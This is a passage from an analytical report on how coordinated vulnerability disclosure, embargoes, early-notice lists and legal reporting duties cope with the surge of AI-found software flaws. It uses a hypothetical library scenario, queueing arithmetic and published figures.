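Some findings already overlap, as the PHP reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz showed. Another overlap may involve dnsmasq, a small network program common in home routers. Anthropic's ledger includes CVE-2026-4890 and CVE-2026-4892 in dnsmasq, and the website Anti-Abuse lists the same two IDs among OpenAI's findings. It is unclear from the shared IDs who reported first, or whether one company found the flaws only after the other's report.

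Suppose four finders report the same critical flaw in Libsatchel to its maintainers in the week of January 11, 2027, after Anthropic's new deadlines take effect. One finder is an independent researcher who uses the OpenSSF model.

| Finder | Report sent | Deadline | What outsiders can see before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 11 | February 10 | A hash and severity ratings |
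| OpenAI | January 13 | None | Nothing |
| Independent researcher | January 14 | April 14 | Nothing |
| Google's Big Sleep | January 15 | April 15 | Libsatchel's name, by about January 22 |

The flaw becomes public on February 10, even if the other finders would have allowed more time. Its existence becomes public by January 22, although Anthropic is withholding the project's name. Each developer's policy is coherent on its own, but together they leave the maintainers with the shortest deadline and the least secrecy of any of the policies.

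If the maintainers release a fix on February 2, Anthropic and Google would both wait until March 4 to publish the full details, so that downstream users have time to install it. The OpenSSF model has no such delay, so the independent researcher could publish the details on the day of the fix. By then, OpenAI would have had the chance to protect its own servers, but Google's product teams would not.

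A project that doesn't answer would be worse off, because Anthropic would aim to take the report to a coordinator on January 26 but still plan to publish on February 10. If the coordinator is CERT/CC, it would have 15 days to find the downstream vendors instead of its usual 45. Anthropic could grant more time for a hard repair, but the coordinator would have to ask for it before knowing how many vendors were affected.

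None of the three companies has published a rule for what to do when it learns that another developer has reported the same flaw. The maintainers may be the only people who hold all four reports, and they can use CERT/CC's method. They would accept February 10 as the date for everyone, tell each finder that there are others, and ask Anthropic for its 14-day extension, which is the only negotiation that matters because no other finder's deadline is close. They might also ask Google to leave the name off its list, although Project Zero prefers to apply one rule to everyone.

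The ledger cannot detect this overlap, because two companies describing the same flaw in different words produce unrelated hashes. Anthropic has missed duplicates even among its own findings, and in November it lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reports repeated others it had already sent. A coordinator that received every developer's reports could match them, which is part of what the White House wants from Gold Eagle, but developers take part voluntarily and a maintainer may hear from them first.

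Four parties finding the same flaw in one week also suggests that an attacker may soon find it. When OpenSSL learned that a second party had found Heartbleed, it took that as a reason to publish the same day. Zorz does not list rediscovery among the triggers in OpenAI's plan, and Project Zero's deadline stays at 90 days however many people report the flaw. Anthropic has shortened the deadline for all its reports, so maintainers also have less time to fix flaws that nobody else has found.

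## Can coordination keep up with the number of AI findings?

Shorter deadlines give maintainers less time for each flaw, and the number of flaws is also growing. The clearest public record of that growth is Anthropic's dashboard, which counts what its models have found in open-source code. The table compares Anthropic's first figures, from May 2026, with its November 2 update. The May candidate count comes from Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026).

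| Anthropic's findings in open-source code | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws, before anyone checked them | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those months, Anthropic sent about 650 reports and counted about 100 new patches a month. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers reject some reports, decline to fix others and sometimes publish a fix that Anthropic doesn't notice.

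Patrick Garrity is much harsher in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, 15 more than in early September, while the total number of findings had risen by nearly 12,000. But the ledger names a flaw only after its disclosure window closes, so it lags behind the dashboard. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries into 217 fixed, 4,866 reported, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The fixed and reported entries add up to almost exactly the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the other 400 or so patched flaws are probably among the 4,866.

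VulnCheck itself noted in its September review that the dashboard listed 421 patches, while the ledger listed 202. By the dashboard's count, about 200 fixes arrived in roughly two months, not 15. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also concludes that part of the criticism rests on a misreading, and adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Even so, 200 fixes in two months is slow when 650 reports arrive every month.

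By November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. CVE.ICU, another tracker, had 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Forecasters at FIRST had expected about 66,000 for 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. Bressers, who works at VulnCheck, attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck traced only 442 of this year's records, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*.

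Some of these records describe harmless bugs. According to jericho.blog (2026), the Linux kernel developers, the third-largest source of CVE records in 2025, knowingly assign IDs to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities. This practice inflates the totals in both years, so it is unlikely to explain the doubling.

Microsoft's monthly releases have grown even faster. A year ago the company averaged around 100 fixes a month. It released 418 in August (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*), more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) puts the year's total above 5,100 and reports that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix them.

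PHP's small security team spends time on many reports that don't reveal a new flaw. Between July 1 and October 14, it published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or not reproducible, or about seven for every CVE (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Someone on the team looked at each of the closed reports, and the team still has a backlog.

Current figures for CERT/CC's caseload and staff are hard to find, so outsiders have to rely on judgements such as Katie Moussouris's warning that CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme the size of Gold Eagle.

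### Why volume breaks embargoes

Little's law, a result in queueing theory that John Little proved in 1961, relates the size of a queue to how fast work arrives and how long it stays:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of open cases, λ is the average number that arrive each month, and W is the average number of months a case stays open. The law holds for any stable queue, regardless of the order in which people handle cases.

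A coordinator that receives 1,000 reports a month and keeps each one private for three months holds 3,000 undisclosed reports at once. If reading, reproducing and answering a report takes four hours, each month's reports take 4,000 hours, or about 25 people working 160 hours each. This estimate excludes writing fixes and contacting downstream vendors.

Keeping 3,000 secrets also makes leaks more likely. If ten organisations know each secret, and each organisation leaks it at the illustrative rate of 0.0005 a week used for the PHP-sized embargo, then 3,000 × 10 × 0.0005 = 15 secrets leak every week. Any single embargo has about a 94% chance of lasting 13 weeks without a leak, so an organiser who looks at one case at a time would think the process was working well, even while the coordinator dealt with about three leaks every working day.

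Shortening embargoes proportionally reduces the number of reports that must be kept secret at once. Openwall's private lists, which have short embargoes, had only about four reports open at any time this year. With 90-day embargoes, they would have had about 41. But shorter embargoes don't reduce the work of taking in new reports, which in the example needs 25 people whether each embargo lasts one month or three. If the number of new reports a coordinator receives doubled in a year, as CVE records have, it would have to halve its embargoes to keep the number of open reports the same.

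The law does not apply to a queue that keeps growing, as Anthropic's appears to be. If 650 reports arrive each month and maintainers patch 100, the backlog grows by 550 a month and the average wait keeps rising. Eventually embargoes reach their deadlines before the flaws are fixed, and users learn of flaws that have no patch.

Overload can also spread embargoed information to more people and companies. Stanley, who blamed the flood of reports for accidental disclosures, also told the oss-security list that developers were pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get through them faster. Some had become so used to this help that they resisted being told to stop. Colleagues replied that, under some corporate licences, providers promise to keep one customer's data from reaching another, and that new data takes about six months to reach a model, which is longer than Stanley's projects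 keep an embargo. This is fairly reassuring about training, but the details of an unpatched flaw are still stored on another company's servers.

### Where the work piles up

Someone has to reproduce a flaw before anyone else can act on it. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". AI can do part of this work. For example, the PHP team's Daybreak Red can follow a proof of concept through PHP's code to test the claimed impact. But Daubois writes that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

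Models are less reliable at rating how serious a flaw is than at finding real ones. By May, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating. More than a third would therefore have received urgent attention they did not need.

AI can help sort duplicate reports within one queue. PHP's tools group reports that reach the same root cause by different routes, which would have suited the memory flaw that Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported. Anthropic has done less well with its own findings. Poireault reports that by October the company had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Anthropic's November correction left only 3,225 on the dashboard, so perhaps a third of what those maintainers received was duplicates or errors.

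Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate only when it repeats another of its own, so VulnCheck is wrong to read the growing number of duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. VulnCheck's worry is still reasonable, since its September review found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Software cannot merge a report with one it cannot see in another company's queue.

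Writing the fix is slower. Anthropic estimated in May that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. By Little's law, if the three volunteers who maintain Libsatchel received ten such flaws a month, they would have about five repairs under way at any time. AI can draft patches quickly, but drafts for difficult flaws are often wrong. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information and whether the model could try again after a check. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior.

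Few patches met that standard. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to solve them. That may be too pessimistic, because they chose hard flaws and AI developers have since released stronger models. Skilled people also make this kind of mistake, as PHP's repeated failures to fix its memory flaw show.

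Old versions take more work to fix than the current one, and often nobody is responsible for them. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), an update from Chainguard on its Athena coalition, reports that many AI findings affect only old releases, because the models scan what people run. Maintainers usually refuse fixes for those releases, since they no longer have a branch of the code to put them in. A model can adapt a patch to an old release, but someone still has to test it on the products that use that release and take responsibility if it breaks them.

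Chainguard writes that Athena's bottleneck was responsible disclosure, never producing fixes. Its own figures don't clearly support this. Athena's findings rose from more than 20,000 in June to more than 40,000, but Chainguard still gives the number of patches as more than 2,000. Fixes may have stalled too, or Chainguard may not have updated a rounded number.

A finished fix still needs a CVE ID, an advisory and a disclosure date. Daubois writes that GitHub now takes weeks to review some advisories, which delays projects that depend on it for CVE IDs. PHP avoids the wait because it assigns its own IDs. This stage also depends heavily on a few people. Help Net Security notes that a dip in published flaws often means somebody was ill or on holiday.

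AI has helped less with installing updates than with any other stage. Every operator has to test and install the updates on its own machines, and Microsoft's customers now receive about ten times as many as a year ago. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells software for managing updates, told Krebs that only 217 of this year's roughly 95,000 CVEs had been added to CISA's list of exploited flaws. About 44% of the exploited flaws were in devices at the edge of a network or in tools for managing computers and connecting to them remotely.

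An operator could therefore focus on a few updates, but severity scores do not reliably identify them. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that the one flaw in Microsoft's November release that attackers were known to be using, in Outlook, scored 6.5 out of 10. Microsoft had rated 63 others critical.

### Which remedies work

The best-supported measure is checking findings before sending them. The security firms that review Anthropic's findings confirmed 94.2% of them as real. By contrast, curl's maintainers had judged 25 of 34 Anthropic findings by early November, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rating the other six as low severity. VulnCheck links the curl findings to OSS Scanner, which sends reports without human review.

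One project is a small sample, and the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainer won't fix it, for example because attackers normally can't reach the affected code. But maintainers need the finder to have already separated such bugs from those worth fixing. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) sensibly recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Checking is also slow, and the firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates.

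Proof of a flaw helps a maintainer more than a patch does. The maintainer has to study an unfamiliar patch closely, and one that passes the tests but leaves the flaw exploitable another way could take more time than it saves. Daubois asks for the smallest script that triggers the problem, the version and configuration, and a plain statement of what an attacker controls and gains. Reporters most often leave out the impact, which determines the severity.

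Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company now takes their existing workload into account, which shortens their queue but leaves more unreported flaws waiting at Anthropic. In May it was holding 827 confirmed flaws that it believed were of high or critical severity and had not yet reported. Fewer people knew about those flaws, so a leak was less likely, but nobody was fixing them.

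Grouping reports by root cause saves work in proportion to the number of repeats, but PHP has not published how much time it saves. Bagnall's estimate for Samba gives a rough idea of the savings. If a third of valid bugs arrive twice, a quarter of valid reports are repeats. In the example, that would reduce 1,000 reports to 750 distinct flaws and 3,000 open cases to 2,250. Intake work would shrink by less, because somebody still has to recognise the repeats.

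Releasing fixes in batches interrupts operators less often, and Microsoft's monthly schedule shows that a vendor can ship more than a thousand at once. But finished fixes have to wait for the next release, about half a month on average with a monthly cycle. For a coordinator with 1,000 flaws a month, Little's law implies that this wait adds 500 flaws to the number under embargo at any time. Batching therefore suits minor flaws better than critical ones. It also suits companies that keep their code private better than open-source projects that write their fixes in public.

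Paid staff may matter more than any of these methods. Mozilla, which employs engineers to work on Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one release while testing Mythos Preview. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for companies, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The two sets of flaws may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough.

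A project needs few staff by company standards. PHP published or closed 121 cases in three and a half months, or about 35 a month. At the four hours per case assumed earlier, intake alone would take most of one full-time person's time. That is a lot to ask of volunteers but very little for the businesses that run on PHP. Help Net Security advises teams that maintain code to expect roughly twice their previous workload.

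Machine-readable advisories help after the embargo ends. Chainguard is publishing its advisories in OSV, a standard format that lists the affected versions so that a scanner can check them against what is installed. Athena's first batch of about 50 covers flaws that projects had already fixed in their current versions, sometimes years ago, without requesting a CVE ID. Without a published record, scanners cannot warn people still running the old versions. Chainguard chose low-risk flaws to find out what breaks before it publishes thousands more, so there is little evidence yet about how many operators act on the feed.

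Automated case handling could prevent some accidental leaks by tracking who knows about each flaw and when each embargo ends. This matters if Bressers is right that most leaks happen because somebody forgot a step. But no published trial seems to show that VINCE or the Vultron protocol reduces leaks. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first. If software halved the four hours spent on each report, the coordinator in the example would need about 13 people for intake instead of 25, but it would still hold 3,000 secrets unless fixes also came faster.

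## Who should be told early, and how can everyone else be reached?

Whatever software a coordinator uses to track its cases, a person still has to decide who hears of a flaw before the public. An organisation may have a claim to early notice because it can fix the code, many people depend on it, it needs a long time to act, it has kept secrets before, or its competitors are getting notice. The table applies these grounds to the Libsatchel flaw, with a rank of 1 for the strongest claim. The ranks are rough judgements.

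| | Ability to fix | Users protected | Time needed | Record of secrecy | Equal treatment means notice on the same day as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream maintainer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Nobody; it has no competitor |
| Volunteer distribution | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Commercial distributions |
| Large cloud | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | The small host |
| Small host | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | The large cloud |
| Security vendor | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Rival security vendors |
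| Hospital | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | Other hospitals |

The hospital ranks first on time needed, because it has to test an update on medical equipment, and last on every other ranked criterion. But early notice only helps an organisation that can use it, and the hospital can do little until a fixed package exists. The ability to use the notice therefore works best as a requirement for early notice, with the other criteria determining how early each organisation is told.

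Choosing between the large cloud and the small host is harder, because counting users favours the cloud and equal treatment favours neither. The leak model used earlier for the PHP embargo suggests a compromise. In that model, two weeks' notice was worthwhile for a member that covered more than 0.1% of users, which would be 10,000 people if Libsatchel has ten million users. For two days' notice, the threshold falls to about 1,400, so a host with 2,000 customers would qualify. A thousand such hosts would cover a fifth of all users and add about a 13% chance of a leak during those two days. Although these numbers are only illustrative, they give good reason to offer small organisations shorter notice rather than none.

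### The complaints about fairness

Developers of Xen have argued in public since 2012 about who should get early notice. Xen is open-source software that lets one physical computer run many rented virtual machines, so many of its users are hosting companies. In *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (2012), a mailing-list message, a developer who signs as Ian pointed out that early notice is more useful to a host than to a software maker. A Linux distribution can only prepare an update, but a host can immediately install the fix on its own servers, making its customers safer than those of a rival that is not on the early-notice list. Ian thought no list could be fair "unless you let everyone in". The alternative was to tell only the people needed to write the fix, and to publish as soon as they had tested it.

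Publishing at once is fair mainly because it leaves everyone equally unprepared. Ian expected it to do little harm, because attackers would have little reason to build an exploit for a flaw that everyone was already fixing. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but in October 2026 mass attacks on PHP followed the release within hours.

Companies can also use early notice as a selling point without breaking any rule. Broadcom (2026) wrote that it held its corrected PHP images until the PHP Foundation published. It then released them to customers of its TrueSource service in less than an hour and put out its free Bitnami images the same afternoon. The post's title advertises this speed, and a few hours mattered that day, though the paying customers fund the engineers who work this quickly.

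Access to the strongest bug-finding models has become another way into an embargo, since whoever finds a flaw is in the group from the start. The PHP Foundation got the PHP project into Patch the Planet, which gave the project use of OpenAI's restricted models. The foundation also worked with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security programme, on the Claude Mythos scan. Socket, a company that checks open-source packages, announced that it was in the first group admitted to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, along with Calif, Semgrep and Trail of Bits. A volunteer project with no foundation to apply for it may first see what such a model can do when a stranger reports a flaw and the deadline is already running. The models' developers point out that the same models can build attacks, but this becomes a weaker reason to restrict access as freely downloadable models catch up.

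Small and foreign projects have long complained about being told late, most loudly after Meltdown and Spectre, when FreeBSD got 11 days' notice. A rule that admitted only large organisations would also leave out individuals who matter. When PHP moved its release forward, for example, a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

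A rule can also exclude people by accident. *Pre-notification dilemmas* (2023), a blog post about curl, describes how the distributions' private list declined to embargo flaws whose fixes were already in curl's public code. The author had thought early notice helped the distributions, but decided to stop sending it. The list's rule looks better now that AI models can read every public change, but it hurt the distributions' users, who had no say in it.

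The people with the strongest complaint run versions that nobody upstream maintains. PHP's own fixes covered only version 8.2 and later. CloudLinux's *Critical PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 / CVE-2026-109619* (2026) reports that the software company had corrected packages for every version from 5.2 to 8.5 by 20:55 UTC on release day, about seven hours after the release. Upsun's *Critical PHP security patches* (2026) explains that the hosting platform updated PHP 8.2 and later first, and protected 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 with filters at the edge of its network while it worked on them. Customers of companies that maintain old code can therefore often get fixes for it, which is a good argument for telling such companies early. Igor Seletskiy, CloudLinux's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that advance notice of a Linux flaw had let the company test the fix thoroughly, put it in its beta channel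 right after the announcement, and release it to everyone a day later.

The standard reply to all these complaints is that each new member raises the risk of a leak. OpenSSF adds that running a list makes more work for the volunteers who are writing the fix, and leaves providers to ask for admission themselves. The objections about leaks and workload are both right, but they don't settle which hundred organisations to include.

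### Designs that ease the conflict

Xen has used published admission criteria the longest. Its early-notification list was at first limited to "large" hosting providers and "widely-deployed" products. The Xen wiki's *Security vulnerability process (draft)* records a proposal to drop both conditions, and Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted* (2013) reports that Xen's committers approved it unanimously.

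The Xen Project's *Security policy* now lets any public hosting provider, vendor of Xen-based systems or distributor that offers a genuine service apply for early notice of flaws. A free project with two or three developers who each work three or four hours a week will very likely qualify, but one with a single developer working a few hours a month probably won't. An organisation that only uses Xen itself must run about 300,000 virtual machines, which rules out nearly every hospital.

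Applicants write to a public mailing list, with links to web pages that prove what they do. The security team cannot accept an incomplete application, and a rejected applicant can appeal. The policy also lists the roughly 75 members, which range from Amazon to tiny hosts and include Huawei, Alibaba and Qihoo 360. Microsoft no longer admits those three companies to its own programme.

The criteria faced a hard test in autumn 2014 with advisory XSA-108. Amazon, Rackspace and IBM's SoftLayer had to restart their public clouds, according to eWeek's *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure*. Some providers told customers why their machines would restart, while others asked whether they were allowed to. A later review, *Security policy ambiguities*, found the rules on announcements and membership unclear.

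Xen's change log shows 27 organisations joining the early-notification list between September 26 and October 1, including SoftLayer on September 29. Word of the restarts probably prompted many of them to join. The group therefore grew fastest during the most sensitive week of the embargo. This seems to have done no harm, since eWeek describes an orderly repair, but a project that expects such a rush should process applications when no embargo is under way. Making the list public also has a smaller drawback, because it shows attackers whose email may contain details of the flaw.

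Xen's security team also makes the process fairer without leaking anything by explaining its controversial secret decisions once the embargo is over. After the list has the details, only the team can change the disclosure date, so members cannot pressure the finder to move it to suit their own schedules.

Organisers can widen disclosure in stages, as PHP's did and as OpenAI later set out in a plan. Xen has a simpler version, taking about a week to prepare the advisory and then giving its whole list two working weeks. But news can spread between stages, as Chainguard's early hint about PHP showed.

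**Giving each role only what it needs.** A security vendor needs to know what an attack looks like, a small host needs a corrected package, and a hospital needs a date and a list of products. Microsoft's programme already works this way for its Chinese members. But OpenSSF sensibly suggests that a notice can name the code path and settings involved, so that recipients can tell whether they are affected. Madhavapeddy's AI agent needed about that much information to attack cohttp, so withholding the exploit gives less protection than it used to.

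Xen members may tell their users only that an issue exists, what its advisory number is, and when the advisory is due to be published. They could also give the CVE number until June 2014, when Xen withdrew that permission to follow MITRE's policy. The PHP embargo began to fail publicly over this kind of detail.

Announcing a release date lets operators arrange staff, and CloudLinux put the hour of the PHP release at the top of its public notice. But attackers also learn from the date which program to search. They learn least when the date is routine. If Libsatchel released something on the second Tuesday of every month, attackers would learn nothing from that date, whereas they learn nearly everything from an emergency date for a small library. PHP has so much code to search that an official warning a day or two ahead seems worth the risk, at least once the fix is finished.

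Cloudflare (2026) turned on firewall rules for the PHP flaws by default before the public knew of them. The rules checked incoming requests, and also replies, to stop exposed data from reaching an attacker. They also protect sites running old versions. But a rule describes the attack it blocks. Fastly, a competitor with a commercial interest in the comparison, concluded from PHP2Shell that premature mitigations can expose a flaw and that customers need control over fixes. The technical concern is still sound, especially for rules that run on customers' own machines, where anyone can read them. Rules that stay on the provider's servers are safer, though a patient attacker can send test requests and see which ones are blocked.

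Xen allows something similar with real patches. According to the Xen Project's account of its 2015 changes, its policy now specifies when hosts may install a fix on public systems during the embargo. The security team normally agrees unless customers could work out the flaw from changes in the software's behavior. Ian objected to this advantage, but Xen accepted it and opened the list to smaller hosts, which seems better for those hosts' customers.

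Sanctions have the thinnest record. Microsoft can enforce a contract and has expelled a member. Xen makes applicants promise confidentiality, but its policy names no penalty for breaking the promise. After Chainguard's early release, the only penalty outsiders could see was bad publicity.

Expelling a leaker leaves its customers, who did nothing wrong, without a fix on release day. Shorter notice next time is a better sanction, and Vanhoef chose it for OpenBSD after KRACK. The member can still prepare, and an organiser can lengthen the notice again once the member has kept a few embargoes. Organisers cannot sanction someone who never agreed to the embargo, like the forum user who posted PHP's CVE IDs.

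### Finding the copies

None of these designs helps Libsatchel's router manufacturer, which has forgotten that it uses the library and so will never apply to a list. PHP has the same problem on a larger scale. Sanabria, a security analyst writing in the second week after the release, listed a 12-year-old D-Link router, Cisco portals and network storage boxes among the products that contain PHP. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that makers of such products were still checking them the day after the release, though Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat had already published advisories.

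Public dependency data is the easiest place to start. Package registries, the sites where programmers download libraries, record which packages require which others, so a maintainer can list the open-source projects that declare Libsatchel as a dependency. Code search can find some pasted copies by looking for a distinctive function. Neither method shows what code a commercial product contains.

A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product and their versions, is meant to fill that gap. The manufacturer produces it when it builds the software. If the router manufacturer had an SBOM for each model, it could find the models that list Libsatchel in seconds. But tools that build the list from declared dependencies miss code that somebody pasted in under another name, as the manufacturer did six years ago. Devices already in use may have no SBOM. A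 listed component may also be harmless in a given product if the vulnerable function never runs.

SBOMs would also help most before a flaw is public, but asking for them then is dangerous. A coordinator who asks 500 vendors whether they ship Libsatchel tells them all where to look for the flaw. It is safer to collect the lists in advance and search them privately, though an attacker could use a central store of them to find targets. Failing that, the coordinator could ask about fifty libraries at once to hide which one has the flaw. This would make extra work for vendors, and no coordinator appears to have published a trial of it.

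Machine-readable data also has to be complete at release. On October 21, CloudLinux warned that its corrected packages were available before the accompanying security metadata. Until the metadata arrived, an administrator whose tools installed only security updates would not have seen the packages.

### Warning thousands of strangers

Once a flaw is public, anyone can scan the internet for machines that still have it and write to their owners. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos call this vulnerability notification, as opposed to disclosure. They collected the results of ten such campaigns between 2014 and 2024, and the table gives seven of them.

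| Who got the warning | Problem | Channel | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network operators, 2014 | Heartbleed | Email | 57% |
| Network operators, 2016 | Exposed industrial controls and other devices | Email | Up to 18% |
| Website owners, 2016 | WordPress flaws | Mostly email | 25.8% |
| Website owners, 2018 | WordPress flaws | Mostly email | 17% |
| Website owners, 2021 | A privacy setting | Email; letter | 33.9%; 76.3% |
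| Operators of systems behind smart devices, 2024 | Misconfigured servers | Email | 2.25% |
| One internet provider's customers, 2019 | Exposed home services | Provider's email; restricted connection | 75.1%; 86.6% |

These shares include owners who would have fixed the problem anyway. This matters most for Heartbleed, which had been widely reported by the time the emails went out three weeks after its disclosure. The researchers had also excluded 56% of the vulnerable machines they detected. Many were embedded devices whose administrators, like the router's owners in the Libsatchel example, probably had no way to fix them.

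Much of the difficulty is getting warnings delivered. The researchers took addresses from WHOIS, the public register of domain and network address holders, or guessed generic ones, and many messages bounced or were caught by spam filters. In the 2018 campaign they sent 103,819 emails about 20,602 domains, about five per domain, but most owners changed nothing. Recipients asked exactly which machine was affected and what the fault was, but some mail systems reject long lists and attachments. A list of vulnerable machines can also reach the wrong person, so several teams sent a short plain-text message with a private link to the details.

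Letters did much better than email in a 2021 study by Maaß and colleagues, but the researchers put considerable effort into finding the postal addresses by hand. They were writing about a privacy setting that left sites "non-compliant", so some owners may have feared legal trouble more than hackers. Letters are also too slow for a flaw like PHP2Shell. The hosting company FullHost complains in *week of critical vulnerabilities* that attacks are now often under way before even the official advisory email arrives.

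The sender seems to matter more than the medium. When an internet provider emailed its own customers, they fixed 75% of the problems, several times the usual rate for emails from strangers. Restricting customers' connections until they dealt with the warning (a "walled garden") raised the rate by another 11 or 12 percentage points. The study covered 688 selected customers of one medium-sized provider, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. National response teams, another plausible choice of trusted sender, did not work well in the large campaigns because the volume was more than they could handle.

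The newest option is the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for known flaws and sends reports to anyone who can prove they own an address or domain. A hospital can sign up without joining an embargo or learning embargoed details. Researchers behind a 2025 campaign covering more than four million addresses used Shadowserver, but they have not yet reported how many machines were fixed because of their warnings.

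An embargo group could prepare for this stage before the release by scanning public servers for their PHP versions and drafting messages for hosts and internet providers to send within an hour of it. Scanners count PHP versions all the time, so one more scan would give little away. People who own one of Libsatchel's routers don't read advisories or subscribe to alerts. Their internet provider is probably the only sender they would listen to, but it will have nothing useful to tell them until the manufacturer finishes the firmware.

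## What must be reported to governments before a fix is public?

Organisers of an embargo choose whom to tell about a flaw early, but the law may require a member of the group to tell a government they did not choose. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the duty to report begins when a company learns of the flaw or only when attackers use it.

| | European Union | China | United States |
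|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Reliable evidence of exploitation, or a severe incident | A manufacturer learns of a flaw in its product | Nothing; reporting a flaw is voluntary |
| Deadline | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround | Two days | None |
| Who receives it | A national response team, ENISA, and usually other countries' teams | The industry ministry, which shares it with other state bodies | CISA or Gold Eagle, if the reporter chooses |

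### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of the rules apply from December 11, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July guidance. The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and also cover products already on sale. Software that runs only on a provider's own servers usually falls outside the Act, so Libsatchel's cloud company would have nothing to report about its upload service.

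Manufacturers must report a flaw once there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They must also report severe incidents, such as an intrusion that could put malicious code into a product. A flaw that nobody is exploiting needs no report, however serious it is, so most embargoes never trigger the reporting duty. Under CERT/CC's rules, an embargo should end when there is evidence of exploitation, so the duty mostly applies to embargoes that should be ending anyway.

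Suppose the router manufacturer has joined Libsatchel's embargo group and learns at noon on day 30 that attackers have used the flaw to break into its routers. It must send an early warning by noon on day 31 and a fuller notification by noon on day 33. If its corrected firmware is ready on day 40, the final report is due by day 54. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, requires only general information about the exploit and the flaw in the 72-hour notification. But a general description of a flaw in a small library can be enough to guide a search for it, as the cohttp case showed.

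The manufacturer sends each report to the response team of the country where it makes most of its security decisions, and ENISA normally receives it at the same time. That team passes the report to the response teams of every other member state where the product is available, and gives national product-safety authorities the information they need for enforcement. Ruohonen and Timmers point out that vendors distribute much software online without regard to borders, so it is reasonable to assume that every national team will receive reports about such products.

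That could add 28 recipients, counting ENISA. At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, 28 recipients knowing about the flaw from day 30 to day 40 add about a 2% chance of a leak. A leak would also do less additional harm than usual because some attackers already know about the flaw, though it could still inform many more.

A separate duty to inform users may disturb an embargo more. After learning of the exploitation, the manufacturer must inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. The Act sets no deadline in hours, but if the manufacturer does not inform users in good time, the response teams may do so. A manufacturer in an embargo group therefore cannot promise unconditionally to stay silent until the agreed date.

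### When a report can wait

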